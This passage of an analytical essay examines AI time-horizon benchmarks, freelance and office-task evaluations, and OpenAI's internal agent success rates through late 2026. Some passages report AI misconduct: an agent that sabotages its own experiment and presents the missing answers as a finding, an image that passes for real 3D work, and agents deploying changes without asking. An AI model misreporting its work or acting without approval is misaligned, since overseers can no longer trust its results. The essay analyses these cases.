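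The latest experiment avoids the problem of developers who won't give up AI by letting everyone use it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from the end of November, participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight. So newer models give people more help, at least on a task where success is measured by how fast the code runs. The pilot can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI, or whether maintainers would gain as much on their own code.

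### An hour for someone who knows the code

Three of METR's internal issues took contractors between 69 and 93 minutes each, but took a maintainer only five minutes each. A model with a one-hour horizon in early 2025 therefore had roughly even odds of completing a job that would take that maintainer five minutes.

The ratio between contractors' and maintainers' times may not stay the same as jobs get longer. On the four issues in the table, contractors needed 64 to 93 minutes more than maintainers, whether the job took the maintainer 5 minutes or 20. The extra time looks like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the project. If it is, a job that takes a contractor 40 hours would still take a maintainer between 38 and 39 hours, and the difference would hardly matter. If maintainers are instead always 5 to 18 times faster, a current model's 40-hour horizon would correspond to between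 two and eight hours of a maintainer's work.

Witkin expects the reverse, that expertise would shorten long tasks by a larger proportion, because very short ones can't get much shorter. If so, METR's chart also exaggerates the growth rate. Four small jobs aren't enough to settle this. A week-long project probably touches many parts of the code, and a newcomer has to learn each of them, so the extra time a newcomer needs may well grow with the length of the task, but less than proportionally.

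This correction overlaps with the drop in the maintainer-review study, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon fell from 50 minutes to 8, so simply combining the two would count part of the same effect twice. A newcomer who doesn't know a project's conventions works slowly and also writes patches that the maintainers reject.

A maintainer's choice also depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. On the internal issues, maintainers spent an average of 3.5 minutes reviewing each attempt. If a maintainer reviews the agent's patch and does the job by hand when the patch is bad, a 3.5-minute review of a five-minute job saves time only if the agent succeeds more than 70% of the time. For a one-hour job with a ten-minute review, a 17% success rate is enough. The maintainer may save more time by handing over long jobs that the agent often fails than short ones it usually gets right, unless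 reviewing a bad patch takes almost as long as writing a good one.

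## Computer use, freelance projects and office work

Writing software is a small part of the work people do at computers. In May 2025, Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own email. Its researcher Anson Ho gave three reasons why an AI with a one-hour horizon might still be unable to do even ten-minute jobs.

Horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. Ho's example was OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer chores such as editing a document or changing a setting. People took a median of 112 seconds per chore and succeeded about 73% of the time, compared with a little over 40% for the best AI system. But AI could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

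Tamay Besiroglu, whom Ho cites, made the same point with chess. A horizon chart based on chess would show horizons of hours or days for programs in the early 1990s and decades for today's programs. These figures are speculative because they convert playing strength into human thinking time, and nobody knows how well a person would play after thinking for ten years. But the point doesn't depend on exact numbers. Some researchers once saw chess as a good proxy for progress towards AGI, and such a chart would have seemed to confirm their view.

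Ho's second reason is reliability. Many real tasks need a success rate of 95% or more, where horizons are much shorter.

The third is that real tasks are tied to other tasks and depend on knowledge that the AI doesn't have. Ho went through some emails from the past year. To answer one about a possible job, an AI would need to know whether Ho wanted the job and had time to talk. To follow up on a conversation about a project, it would need to know what the two people had said. Giving an AI access to a calendar is easy, but giving it access to every conversation would mean recording people in person, which raises privacy problems.

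If the main reason is that AI lacks context, it should do well on work that comes with a complete brief, but a complete brief won't help much if AI is simply worse at some kinds of work. Later tests of freelance and office work give some idea of how much each reason matters.

### Horizons outside software in 2025

Ho's first reason is the easiest to check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) draws on nine existing benchmarks with public scores and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which is too little to work out both a model's horizon and the slope, meaning how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. In those cases METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, about 0.6, and found the horizon that would produce the published score.

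| Kind of task | Examples of benchmarks | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | METR's suite, LiveCodeBench, MATH, GPQA | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving | Data on Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |
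| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | No meaningful horizon | None |

The levels are now out of date, but they show that computer use was about two years behind software and reasoning and was improving at a similar rate. This is consistent with a fixed gap. At one doubling every four months, a fiftyfold difference in horizon takes about 23 months to make up.

METR didn't know why computer use was so far behind. The OSWorld paper had traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's code instead of looking at a screenshot.

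Videos were a different kind of exception. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about clips shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but that figure doesn't mean much, because a person can skip through a long video, and a question about it may take no more steps to answer than one about a short video.

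METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. This gives some support for extending the trend, but all of the evidence except the driving data came from benchmarks, which are usually cheap to run and score. None of the nine covers the main skills of managers or nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Computer use was the only area with short horizons, so METR couldn't say whether such areas would catch up or stagnate.

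### Longer computer tasks in 2026

Ho expected the best OSWorld score to pass 85% by the end of 2025. Progress was a bit slower, and by mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a later version of the test. Few of the tasks involve more than one or two applications, so even a score this high is weak evidence that AI had nearly solved desktop computer use.

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder set of 108 jobs, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, working out the right amount from messy receipts and tracing the order through email and bank records. Then a new email changes the job. The agent also has to find the employee's details in an old report and resolve an inconsistency that can be settled only by asking the simulated user.

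Opus 4.8 did best, but it completed only 20.6% of the jobs. The agents were good at individual actions such as clicking and coding. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check the result. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. Much of the context they were missing was available in a mailbox or an old report, but they didn't retrieve it, which complicates Ho's third reason.

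METR's shortcut roughly converts these scores into time horizons. The last column below shows the results, assuming a slope of 0.6 and that every task has the median length.

| Test | Median human time | Score | Implied 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld, May 2025 | 2 min | 42.5% | about 1.4 min |
| OSWorld-Verified, mid-2026 | 2 min | 83.5% | about 13 min |
| OSWorld 2.0, June 2026 | 1.6 h | 20.6% | about 20 min |

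The two estimates for 2026 are surprisingly close, given that one set of tasks is 48 times longer than the other. They imply that the horizon for computer use doubled every three and a half to four months, about as fast as METR's horizon. METR's longest horizons in spring 2026 were 12 to 16 hours, roughly 35 to 75 times longer than the computer-use estimates. In 2025 the ratio was between 40 and 100. Computer use has therefore probably kept pace with software without catching up, as the fixed-gap view predicts.

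This is weak evidence, since each estimate comes from a single score and an assumed slope. Length is also an imperfect guide to how hard a job is for agents. They completed almost none of the longest jobs, but *OSWorld 2.0* also found that jobs people consider easy were often hard for agents.

Scores have risen a lot since June, but the newer figures are based on a more generous scoring rule. According to the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model scored 89.3% in November on part of an updated version, OSWorld 2.1. This partial score gives credit for each part of a job that the agent gets right. Under partial scoring, Opus 4.8's June result rises from 20.6% to 54.8%. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, apparently also with partial credit, at roughly 40 minutes per job. Agents can now do most of the work in a typical job of an hour and a half, but these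 figures don't measure how often they finish one.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on complete freelance jobs. The researchers bought samples of past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere, for a total of 240. The projects include animated advertisements, architectural drawings, product designs, games and data analysis. Each consists of a client's brief, the files that came with it and the work that the professional delivered. The professionals reported spending a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours per project.

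Agents get the same brief and files as the professional. Three human evaluators then spend about 11 minutes each comparing the agent's work with the professional's. They judge whether the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

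The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex, so evaluators' opinions probably matter more now than in 2025.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Its successes were mostly on cheaper projects and were worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the possible $143,991. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Failures included a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

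Missing context can't explain most of these failures. The researchers had excluded projects that required talking to the client or working in a team, and the agents had the briefs and files they needed from the professionals themselves. On this evidence, Ho was right to put differences between kinds of work first.

Scores have since risen quickly:

| Date | Best model or agent | Automation rate |
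| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and part of the increase up to then came from a better setup. Agents could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. Each project had a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The latest jump is larger and seems to come mainly from the model. Anthropic lists Fable 5.1, released only two months before Fable 5.2, at 17.9%, and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

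The Center for AI Safety found that the success rates of the three newest models it tested stayed level or rose slightly as the hours a person needed increased. An automation rate of 41.3% on projects with a median of 11.5 hours therefore doesn't establish a 50% horizon of several hours. The models still couldn't do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a fast-moving game. They could finish other work in minutes, including some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

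This supports Scholl's view that human time doesn't measure difficulty across different kinds of work. But Fable 5 succeeded on only about 38 projects, too few to show a gentle slope clearly. Success could also fall with length within each kind of work, even if it doesn't overall. For example, if coding projects tend to be long and music projects short, and models are much better at coding, combining the two could hide a drop in success on longer projects of each kind.

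The result is evidence both for and against the claim about an hour of thinking. A model that completes two-fifths of these projects does a lot of work that takes professionals far longer than an hour. But if success still doesn't fall with length, it will also fail most of the one-hour projects. Someone with a one-hour job in mind would learn more from the kind of job it is than from any time horizon.

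### Office projects with thousands of files

Freelance briefs are unusually complete, whereas in an office the facts needed for a task are more often scattered across old emails and meeting notes. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a benchmark that reproduces this with four invented projects in data science, product management, banking operations and industrial strategy. Each project lasts several weeks, and together they contain 91 tasks, such as building a financial model or preparing a board presentation. The agent has to find what it needs among nearly 2,000 files, including exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict each other.

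The projects span multiple weeks, which adds background to each task but doesn't make it longer. The agent starts each task afresh, without its own earlier work, so this isn't a test of multi-week horizons. Claude Opus 4.8 spent about 24 minutes on a typical task.

Artificial Analysis grades each task against a rubric of yes-or-no checks. These cover whether the agent followed the instructions, found requirements hidden in the files, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusion. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate, but it passed every check on only 3% of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model passed more than half the checks.

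A high pass rate and a low rate of full success can easily go together. If a task has several checks and an agent's chance of passing each one is independent of the others, its chance of passing them all is the product of the separate chances:

| Chance of passing each check | All of 10 checks | All of 20 checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 66% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

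So full success can stay near zero for years while agents steadily improve, then rise quickly. Raising the pass rate from 66% to 90% on each of ten checks multiplies the rate of full success by more than 20. A model with a full-success rate of 3% may therefore still be useful, but passing 66% of checks doesn't mean that a model is two-thirds of the way to doing the job.

The checks in a real benchmark aren't independent of each other. OSWorld 2.0 has an average of 27 checks per job, so an agent with an independent 55% chance of passing each one would almost never complete a job. Opus 4.8 completed one in five. Its mistakes were concentrated in certain jobs, perhaps because one missed email can spoil everything that depends on it.

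The results also help to separate Ho's reasons. Among the stronger models, the pass rate fell from about 55% on checks that needed only the instructions to about 40% on checks that needed five or more files. Scattered information made the work harder, but these models failed nearly half the checks even when the instructions contained everything they needed. Weaker models often missed relevant files, or delivered something unusable or nothing at all. When stronger models failed, they usually produced a plausible document that left out some of the requirements, which can be harder for a busy manager to spot.

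Newer models have improved on the checks. Anthropic reports a pass rate of 66.1% for Fable 5.2 on version 1.1 of the benchmark, compared with 61.5% for Fable 5.1 and 52.0% for GPT-6 Astra. But Fable 5.2 ranks third on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The leaderboard combines the checks with comparisons of how well the models analyze and present their work. Such a ranking shows which model's work is better, but even the top model's work might not be good enough to send to a company's board.

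### Different rules for the same work

In each of these cases, the same model, or even the same piece of work, looks much better under one rule than under another:

| Model and test | More generous rule | Stricter rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8, OSWorld 2.0 | 54.8% with partial credit | 20.6% of jobs complete |
| Opus 4.8, Remote Labor Index | 18.8% accepted by an AI judge | 8.3% accepted by people |
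| GPT-5.5, Remote Labor Index | 17.9% accepted by an AI judge | 6.3% accepted by people |
| Fable 5.1, Epoch AI's own work | 65% of requirements met | No task up to the standard for staff |

The Center for AI Safety built the AI judge to save money and calibrated it on earlier models, where its average score closely matched the one people gave. But it scored the newest models two to three times as high as people did. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator instead of the 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice this, and AI judges are weak at the same kind of computer work as the agents they grade.

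The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for comparing them. But a trend plotted from its scores would have shown automation rates growing much faster than they really did. The same could happen with any automatic score if newer models improve faster at making work look right than at getting it right.

The last row of the table comes from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which follows up on Ho's attempt to automate their own job in February 2026. AI failed all the tasks Ho tried, though Ho expected that to change before the end of the decade. In October, Hong and colleagues tried a wider range of Epoch AI's regular work, including graphic design and planning research, and judged the results as they would judge an employee's. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but the report calls a 65%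 score "still a failed task".

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment or for picking up a style from examples. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch AI's charts, designed one cluttered with too much information.

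*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test in November with six models, and again none met the standard for employees. Two of them had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single scale. One of these, Fable 5.2, also produced acceptable work on 41.3% of the freelance projects. The difference between the freelance result and this one may come as much from the choice of tasks as from the standard, because Epoch AI drops a task once AI can do it. Hong and colleagues had already removed the task of making a basic chart, which Fable 5.1 usually got right on the first try and which Epoch AI now partly automates in its daily work.

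## Research tasks delegated inside AI companies

Epoch AI tested models on a limited range of its own work. OpenAI can review most of the tasks its research staff give to agents on a normal day, and it has sorted them by how long each would take a person. Because these tasks are real work sorted by human time, they come closer than any benchmark to the sceptical reader's "1 hour worth of thinking" on practical questions. But they all come from one company, and nearly all are about building AI.

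OpenAI has published two reports on these tasks, *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026).

### How OpenAI counts a success

According to the September report, OpenAI uses an AI agent to group tasks by the estimated time a human would need. The results exclude tasks with an uncertain outcome and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

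The human times are therefore estimates, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks. Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can also distort the success rate, because outcomes are probably hardest to determine for tasks that require judgment. Suppose agents succeed on 46 of 100 tasks with known outcomes, and on 10 of another 50 whose outcomes nobody can determine. Their true success rate is 37%, but the published figure would be 46%.

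OpenAI updated its method for the November report. These are its estimates of how often agents completed a task without human intervention, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) has the same numbers. Neither article gives a figure for one-hour tasks, but METR's formula can provide a rough one. Assume that the tasks in each band take about as long as its geometric middle, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 for the longer. In October the odds of success were 46 to 54 at 2.8 hours and 35 to 65 at 5.7 hours. The natural logarithms of these odds are −0.16 and −0.62, so b, the drop for each doubling in length, is 0.46.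 The same steps for March give a b of 0.69. The two curves imply:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on one-hour tasks | 46% | 63% |
| 50% time horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% time horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The October figure for one-hour tasks doesn't depend much on where the tasks fall within their bands. It would be 57% if they were all at the short end and 68% if they were all at the long end. So by the autumn, agents working without help could probably do most of the one-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them, which they probably couldn't do in March.

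In its September report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents would complete about 17% of three-day tasks unaided, according to the October curve. The two statements are compatible only because OpenAI's system works under human direction.

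### Help along the way

In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The overall success rate was therefore more than twice the unaided rate. With March's unaided rate of 13%, for example, the overall rate would be above 26%. This estimate is only approximate because the method was revised, but it shows that the success rate depends heavily on whether help is allowed.

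It isn't obvious which rate is fairer. METR's tasks come with complete instructions because nobody will be there to answer questions. A researcher who can check in every half hour has less reason to write everything down, and may start with one vague sentence and correct the agent later. Some interventions rescue an agent that has gone wrong, while others add a detail the researcher forgot or reflect a change of mind about what to build. The unaided rate counts all of these against the agent, so it probably understates what agents could do with complete instructions. But when an agent needs rescuing, a person has to notice the problem, and so does part of the hour's thinking.

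According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. Running time doesn't measure how much human work the agents replaced.

The researchers do value the agents. At list prices, the median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day, and use at the 90th percentile would have cost $23,000. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents. The choice was hypothetical, but agents that fail more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks can be worth that much if failures are easy to spot. A researcher who hands over four three-hour tasks at a 46% success rate can expect about five and a half hours of finished work, minus the time spent checking all four.

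### Monitoring runs and serving models

Success rates varied widely by kind of work. For August 1 to October 18, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users).

On the October curve, a task would have to be about 40 times longer for the success rate to fall that far. Length may explain some of the difference, because the figures are not for tasks of equal length. But a researcher probably learns at least as much from the kind of task as from its length, as the freelance projects also suggested.

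These two figures also don't fit neatly with the view that agents do best where success is easy to check. It is easy to check whether serving code runs and how fast, while deciding whether an odd bump in a training run is a problem seems to require more judgment. Other factors could explain the figures. Serving code has to work with a large existing system, and a mistake may show up only under heavy use. Many monitoring tasks may only involve watching a few numbers and reporting that nothing happened.

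OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of the phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January, the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, their output had grown in every category, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning still made up a very small fraction of the output.

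Researchers asked colleagues for less technical help as agents provided more of it. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Questions also declined in one of the main internal technical support channels, apparently without moving to another channel staffed by people. People used to spend time answering these questions, so the decline is good evidence that agents can handle many real, unplanned problems.

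Researchers that OpenAI interviewed were less impressed with the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in coming up with ideas would last.

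### What people choose to hand over

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure better models alone. The effect could be large. Suppose agents complete 60% of routine tasks and 5% of awkward ones, and never improve. If a third of the delegated tasks are routine, the agents will complete 23% overall. If researchers learn what works and raise the routine share to three-quarters, the agents will complete 46%. In this invented case, the whole rise from March to October would come from better delegation.

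Conversely, the success rate can barely rise even when the agents get much better at both kinds of work. Suppose they then improve to 80% of routine tasks and 40% of awkward ones. The researchers notice and hand over more awkward tasks, until these make up three-quarters of the total. The success rate is now 50%, barely higher than before.

The September report says that OpenAI researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks, which would hide some of the models' improvement. But it also describes growth in monitoring, where agents do unusually well, and this would raise the average even if no model had improved. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for these changes, because three-hour tasks can become harder or easier while still taking a person three hours.

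People also keep some tasks for themselves. If they keep the ones they expect agents to fail, agents' success rate on all one-hour tasks is lower than the 63% estimated for delegated ones. For example, if agents would succeed on 30% of the one-hour tasks that researchers keep, researchers would have to delegate at least 61% of one-hour tasks for agents to succeed on half of them overall. But people also keep some tasks that agents could do easily. A ten-minute fix may take longer to explain than to do, so the short tasks that researchers delegate may be unusually puzzling. That would make agents look worse on short tasks than they are.

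### Anthropic's and Google's measures

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to the company's own index. The Rundown AI explains that leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings.

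| | OpenAI's success rate | Anthropic's index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of what | Tasks researchers gave to agents | The company's AI research and development work |
| Human help | None, in the November figures | Supervision allowed |
| Standard | The agent completes the task | Claude does most of the task |
| Longer tasks | In separate bands | Count for more |

OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% don't show which company has the better agents. If OpenAI's researchers delegated only a tenth of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would complete less than 5% of all such tasks. If Claude led one 26-hour job while people did 74 one-hour jobs, Anthropic's index would be 26%, even though Claude led only one of the 75 jobs.

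In an example from Anthropic, Claude diagnoses and repairs a broken data pipeline, tests the repair, and asks an engineer whether to deploy it. By Anthropic's definition, Claude led this task. Under OpenAI's stricter rule, the engineer's answer might count as an intervention. An agent that deployed the fix without asking could then score higher, which is a good reason not to treat unaided completion as the goal.

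The index measures how much of the work has moved to AI, which a success rate can't. That share reached a quarter in six months, so Claude must have been doing some substantial work on real problems. But the index isn't a time horizon, because it doesn't give Claude's success rate on tasks of any particular length.

In an assessment published on November 5, METR examined whether this work speeds up Anthropic's progress. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

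*Grendel1209's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) argued that OpenAI's November data give reason to doubt that AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace. The two companies' models are similar in capability, so OpenAI should have sped up a lot too. Its researchers were using about ten times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as in July, and each was changing about eight times as much code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled out.

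The worry about counting code as progress is reasonable, but the experiments don't settle it. They require computing power, which OpenAI says may become a more important limit as others disappear. If the computers are already busy, better agents can't run many more experiments, though they may choose better experiments or write better code.

### Naam's comparison with METR

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), newsletter writer Ramez Naam uses the internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly misjudge real work. He estimates that the best model had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1. That is 133 times the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 177 times the one on Google's, which he takes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. These ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's tasks and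 9 minutes for Google's.

Twelve minutes looks plausible. The curve through OpenAI's two October figures gave 16 minutes, but rounding in those figures alone could change that result to anywhere from about 12 to 21 minutes.

The 26.7-hour figure is more doubtful because Naam reconstructed it from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead of using a METR measurement. The usual method is to take models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon, work out how much the horizon grows with each extra point, and apply that rate to newer models. There was good reason to try this, since METR's old suite was unreliable above 16 hours and METR hadn't tested every leading model. But that also put the newest models beyond the range where anyone could check the rate. Suppose the horizon has doubled every five points, and a new model scores 20 points above the last one METR could measure. Its estimated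 horizon would be 16 times longer, but only about ten times longer if the right rate is a doubling every six points.

As a rough check, METR's November update put the best models' 50% horizon at about 40 hours. The 80% horizon is about a fifth of that, or 8 hours, using the average slope on METR's suite, and about a tenth, or 4 hours, using Opus 4.6's flatter curve. Both are far below 26.7 hours, even though the update came almost three months later. METR's newer tasks are more open-ended, which may account for some of the difference. But compared with 4 to 8 hours, OpenAI's 12 minutes is shorter by a factor of 20 to 40 rather than 133.

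Naam also gives smaller ratios, which compare each company's internal figure with the ECI-based estimate for a matching model instead of the best model anywhere. These are 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, which imply benchmark horizons of about 6.6 and 6.2 hours. The larger ratios measure the error from using the estimate for the world's best model to predict what agents can do inside OpenAI or Google. The smaller ratios are the right measure of how much harder real work is than benchmark work, because they don't include differences between models.

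An addendum to Naam's article takes up three objections, including that ECI might not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. The comparison with METR's own results supports the first of these. On the second, matching the models reduces the ratios by a factor of about four, so a lead of that size could explain much of the ratio of 133 but none of the remaining 33. Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't tell whether its agents have a longer horizon on internal work.

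The last objection is that some of the tasks are impossible. Researchers may ask for a speedup that the hardware doesn't allow, or for the cause of a fault that left no trace. This particularly affects an 80% horizon. If one task in five were impossible at every length, an agent would have to complete every other task just to reach 80% overall. Removing impossible tasks from OpenAI's October figures would change the estimates like this:

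| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |
| 10% | 3 h | 26 min |
| 20% | 4 h 8 min | 44 min |

Even the highest of these shares would explain less than a threefold difference, so impossible tasks can't account for most of the 33-fold gap.

Errors in the estimated human times have a similar effect. When an easy ten-minute task ends up in the four-hour band and a hard four-hour task among the short ones, success seems to fall more slowly with length than it really does. This flattens the fitted curve and shortens the 80% horizon. The comparison at 50% is less sensitive to both problems, and the gap is still large, with METR's 40 hours about 18 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes.

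The size of the gap depends partly on whose hours OpenAI is estimating. METR counts the hours a skilled newcomer would need. If OpenAI counts the hours a researcher who already knows the code would need, the two figures aren't directly comparable. On METR's internal issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At those ratios, OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes would correspond to 11 to 40 hours for a newcomer, and 40 hours would close the gap completely. If newcomers instead need a fixed extra hour or so to learn the code, the gap would still be more than tenfold.

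Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The March and October figures are consistent with this but can't confirm it. The 80% horizon estimated from them rose only from 13 minutes to 16, a change small enough to come from rounding. Both estimates also rely on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the two bands.

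The 50% horizon grew quite differently, rising 2.6-fold in seven months, or doubling every five months. At METR's recent pace of doubling about every 3.7 months, it would have risen 3.7-fold. The gap would have widened by about 40% between March and October. A modest change in what researchers chose to delegate could have caused all of that widening or hidden a larger increase.

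## Designing evaluations and judging arguments

OpenAI's figures cover the tasks its researchers chose to hand over, so they mix routine work with work that requires judgment. METR's suite contains hardly any tasks that require judgment. In April 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI described this as a deeper problem than the suite's shortage of hard tasks.

METR tested judgment separately in its November 2026 update. Kinniment and colleagues wanted evidence about whether models can speed up AI research, which also requires deciding what is worth measuring and which arguments to believe. According to Newsroom America, models in one test had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

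### Above the bar but not useful

Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on evaluation-design tasks, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems to contradict METR's verdict on usefulness. If that verdict covers Opus 5.5's designs, then a design must be able to clear the bar without being useful. The most likely explanation is that a design can be competent without being worth running.

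Suppose the owner of the online shop wants to choose between two accounting agents and asks a model to design a test. The model picks 50 old refunds, writes clear instructions and adds a program that compares each agent's answer with the shop's records. Both agents score 50 out of 50. But the shop's problems had always come from customers who returned half an order, and the sample doesn't include any of them. The test therefore doesn't help the owner choose, even though a teacher might give its design a passing grade.

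Evaluations also become less useful as models improve. The best models may now all pass a test that would have separated them in late 2025. If a model designed equally good evaluations two years in a row, the second year's would therefore be less useful. This may be part of why METR's staff found nothing to use even though the designs had improved.

A large improvement can also leave the number of useful designs at or near zero. Suppose graders give each design a score out of 100, with 50 as the bar and 70 as the level at which they would use it. A model's scores are spread around its average with a standard deviation of 10, and the average rises by 22 points a year:

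| | Average score | Designs above the bar | Useful designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A year ago | 30 | 2% | almost none |
| Now | 52 | 58% | 4% |
| In a year, at the same rate | 74 | 99% | 66% |

These invented numbers illustrate how METR's two findings can both be true of a model that is improving fast. In this example, a batch of 20 designs from the current model would have about an even chance of containing nothing useful. The last row depends on the rate staying the same, but the step from competent to useful may well be harder than the step before it.

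METR (2026) had seen similar weaknesses in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5. The model was given 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. Anyone designing an evaluation has to make the same choices. GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake when it misread the missing answers in Epoch AI's pilot experiment.

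METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) draws partly on eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or predicting an opponent's actions. Yet they could complete MirrorCode tasks that involve rewriting a program without seeing its code and would take people weeks. The rewritten program has to behave like the original, which gives the agent a fixed target, whereas an agent studying sunlight has no comparable way to tell whether it has chosen the right approach.

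### What a few graded designs can show

Experts' time limits the size of tests like these, and small tests leave a lot of room for chance. If none of a model's designs is useful, the true rate could still be well above zero:

| Designs graded, none useful | Highest true rate compatible with this result (95% confidence) |
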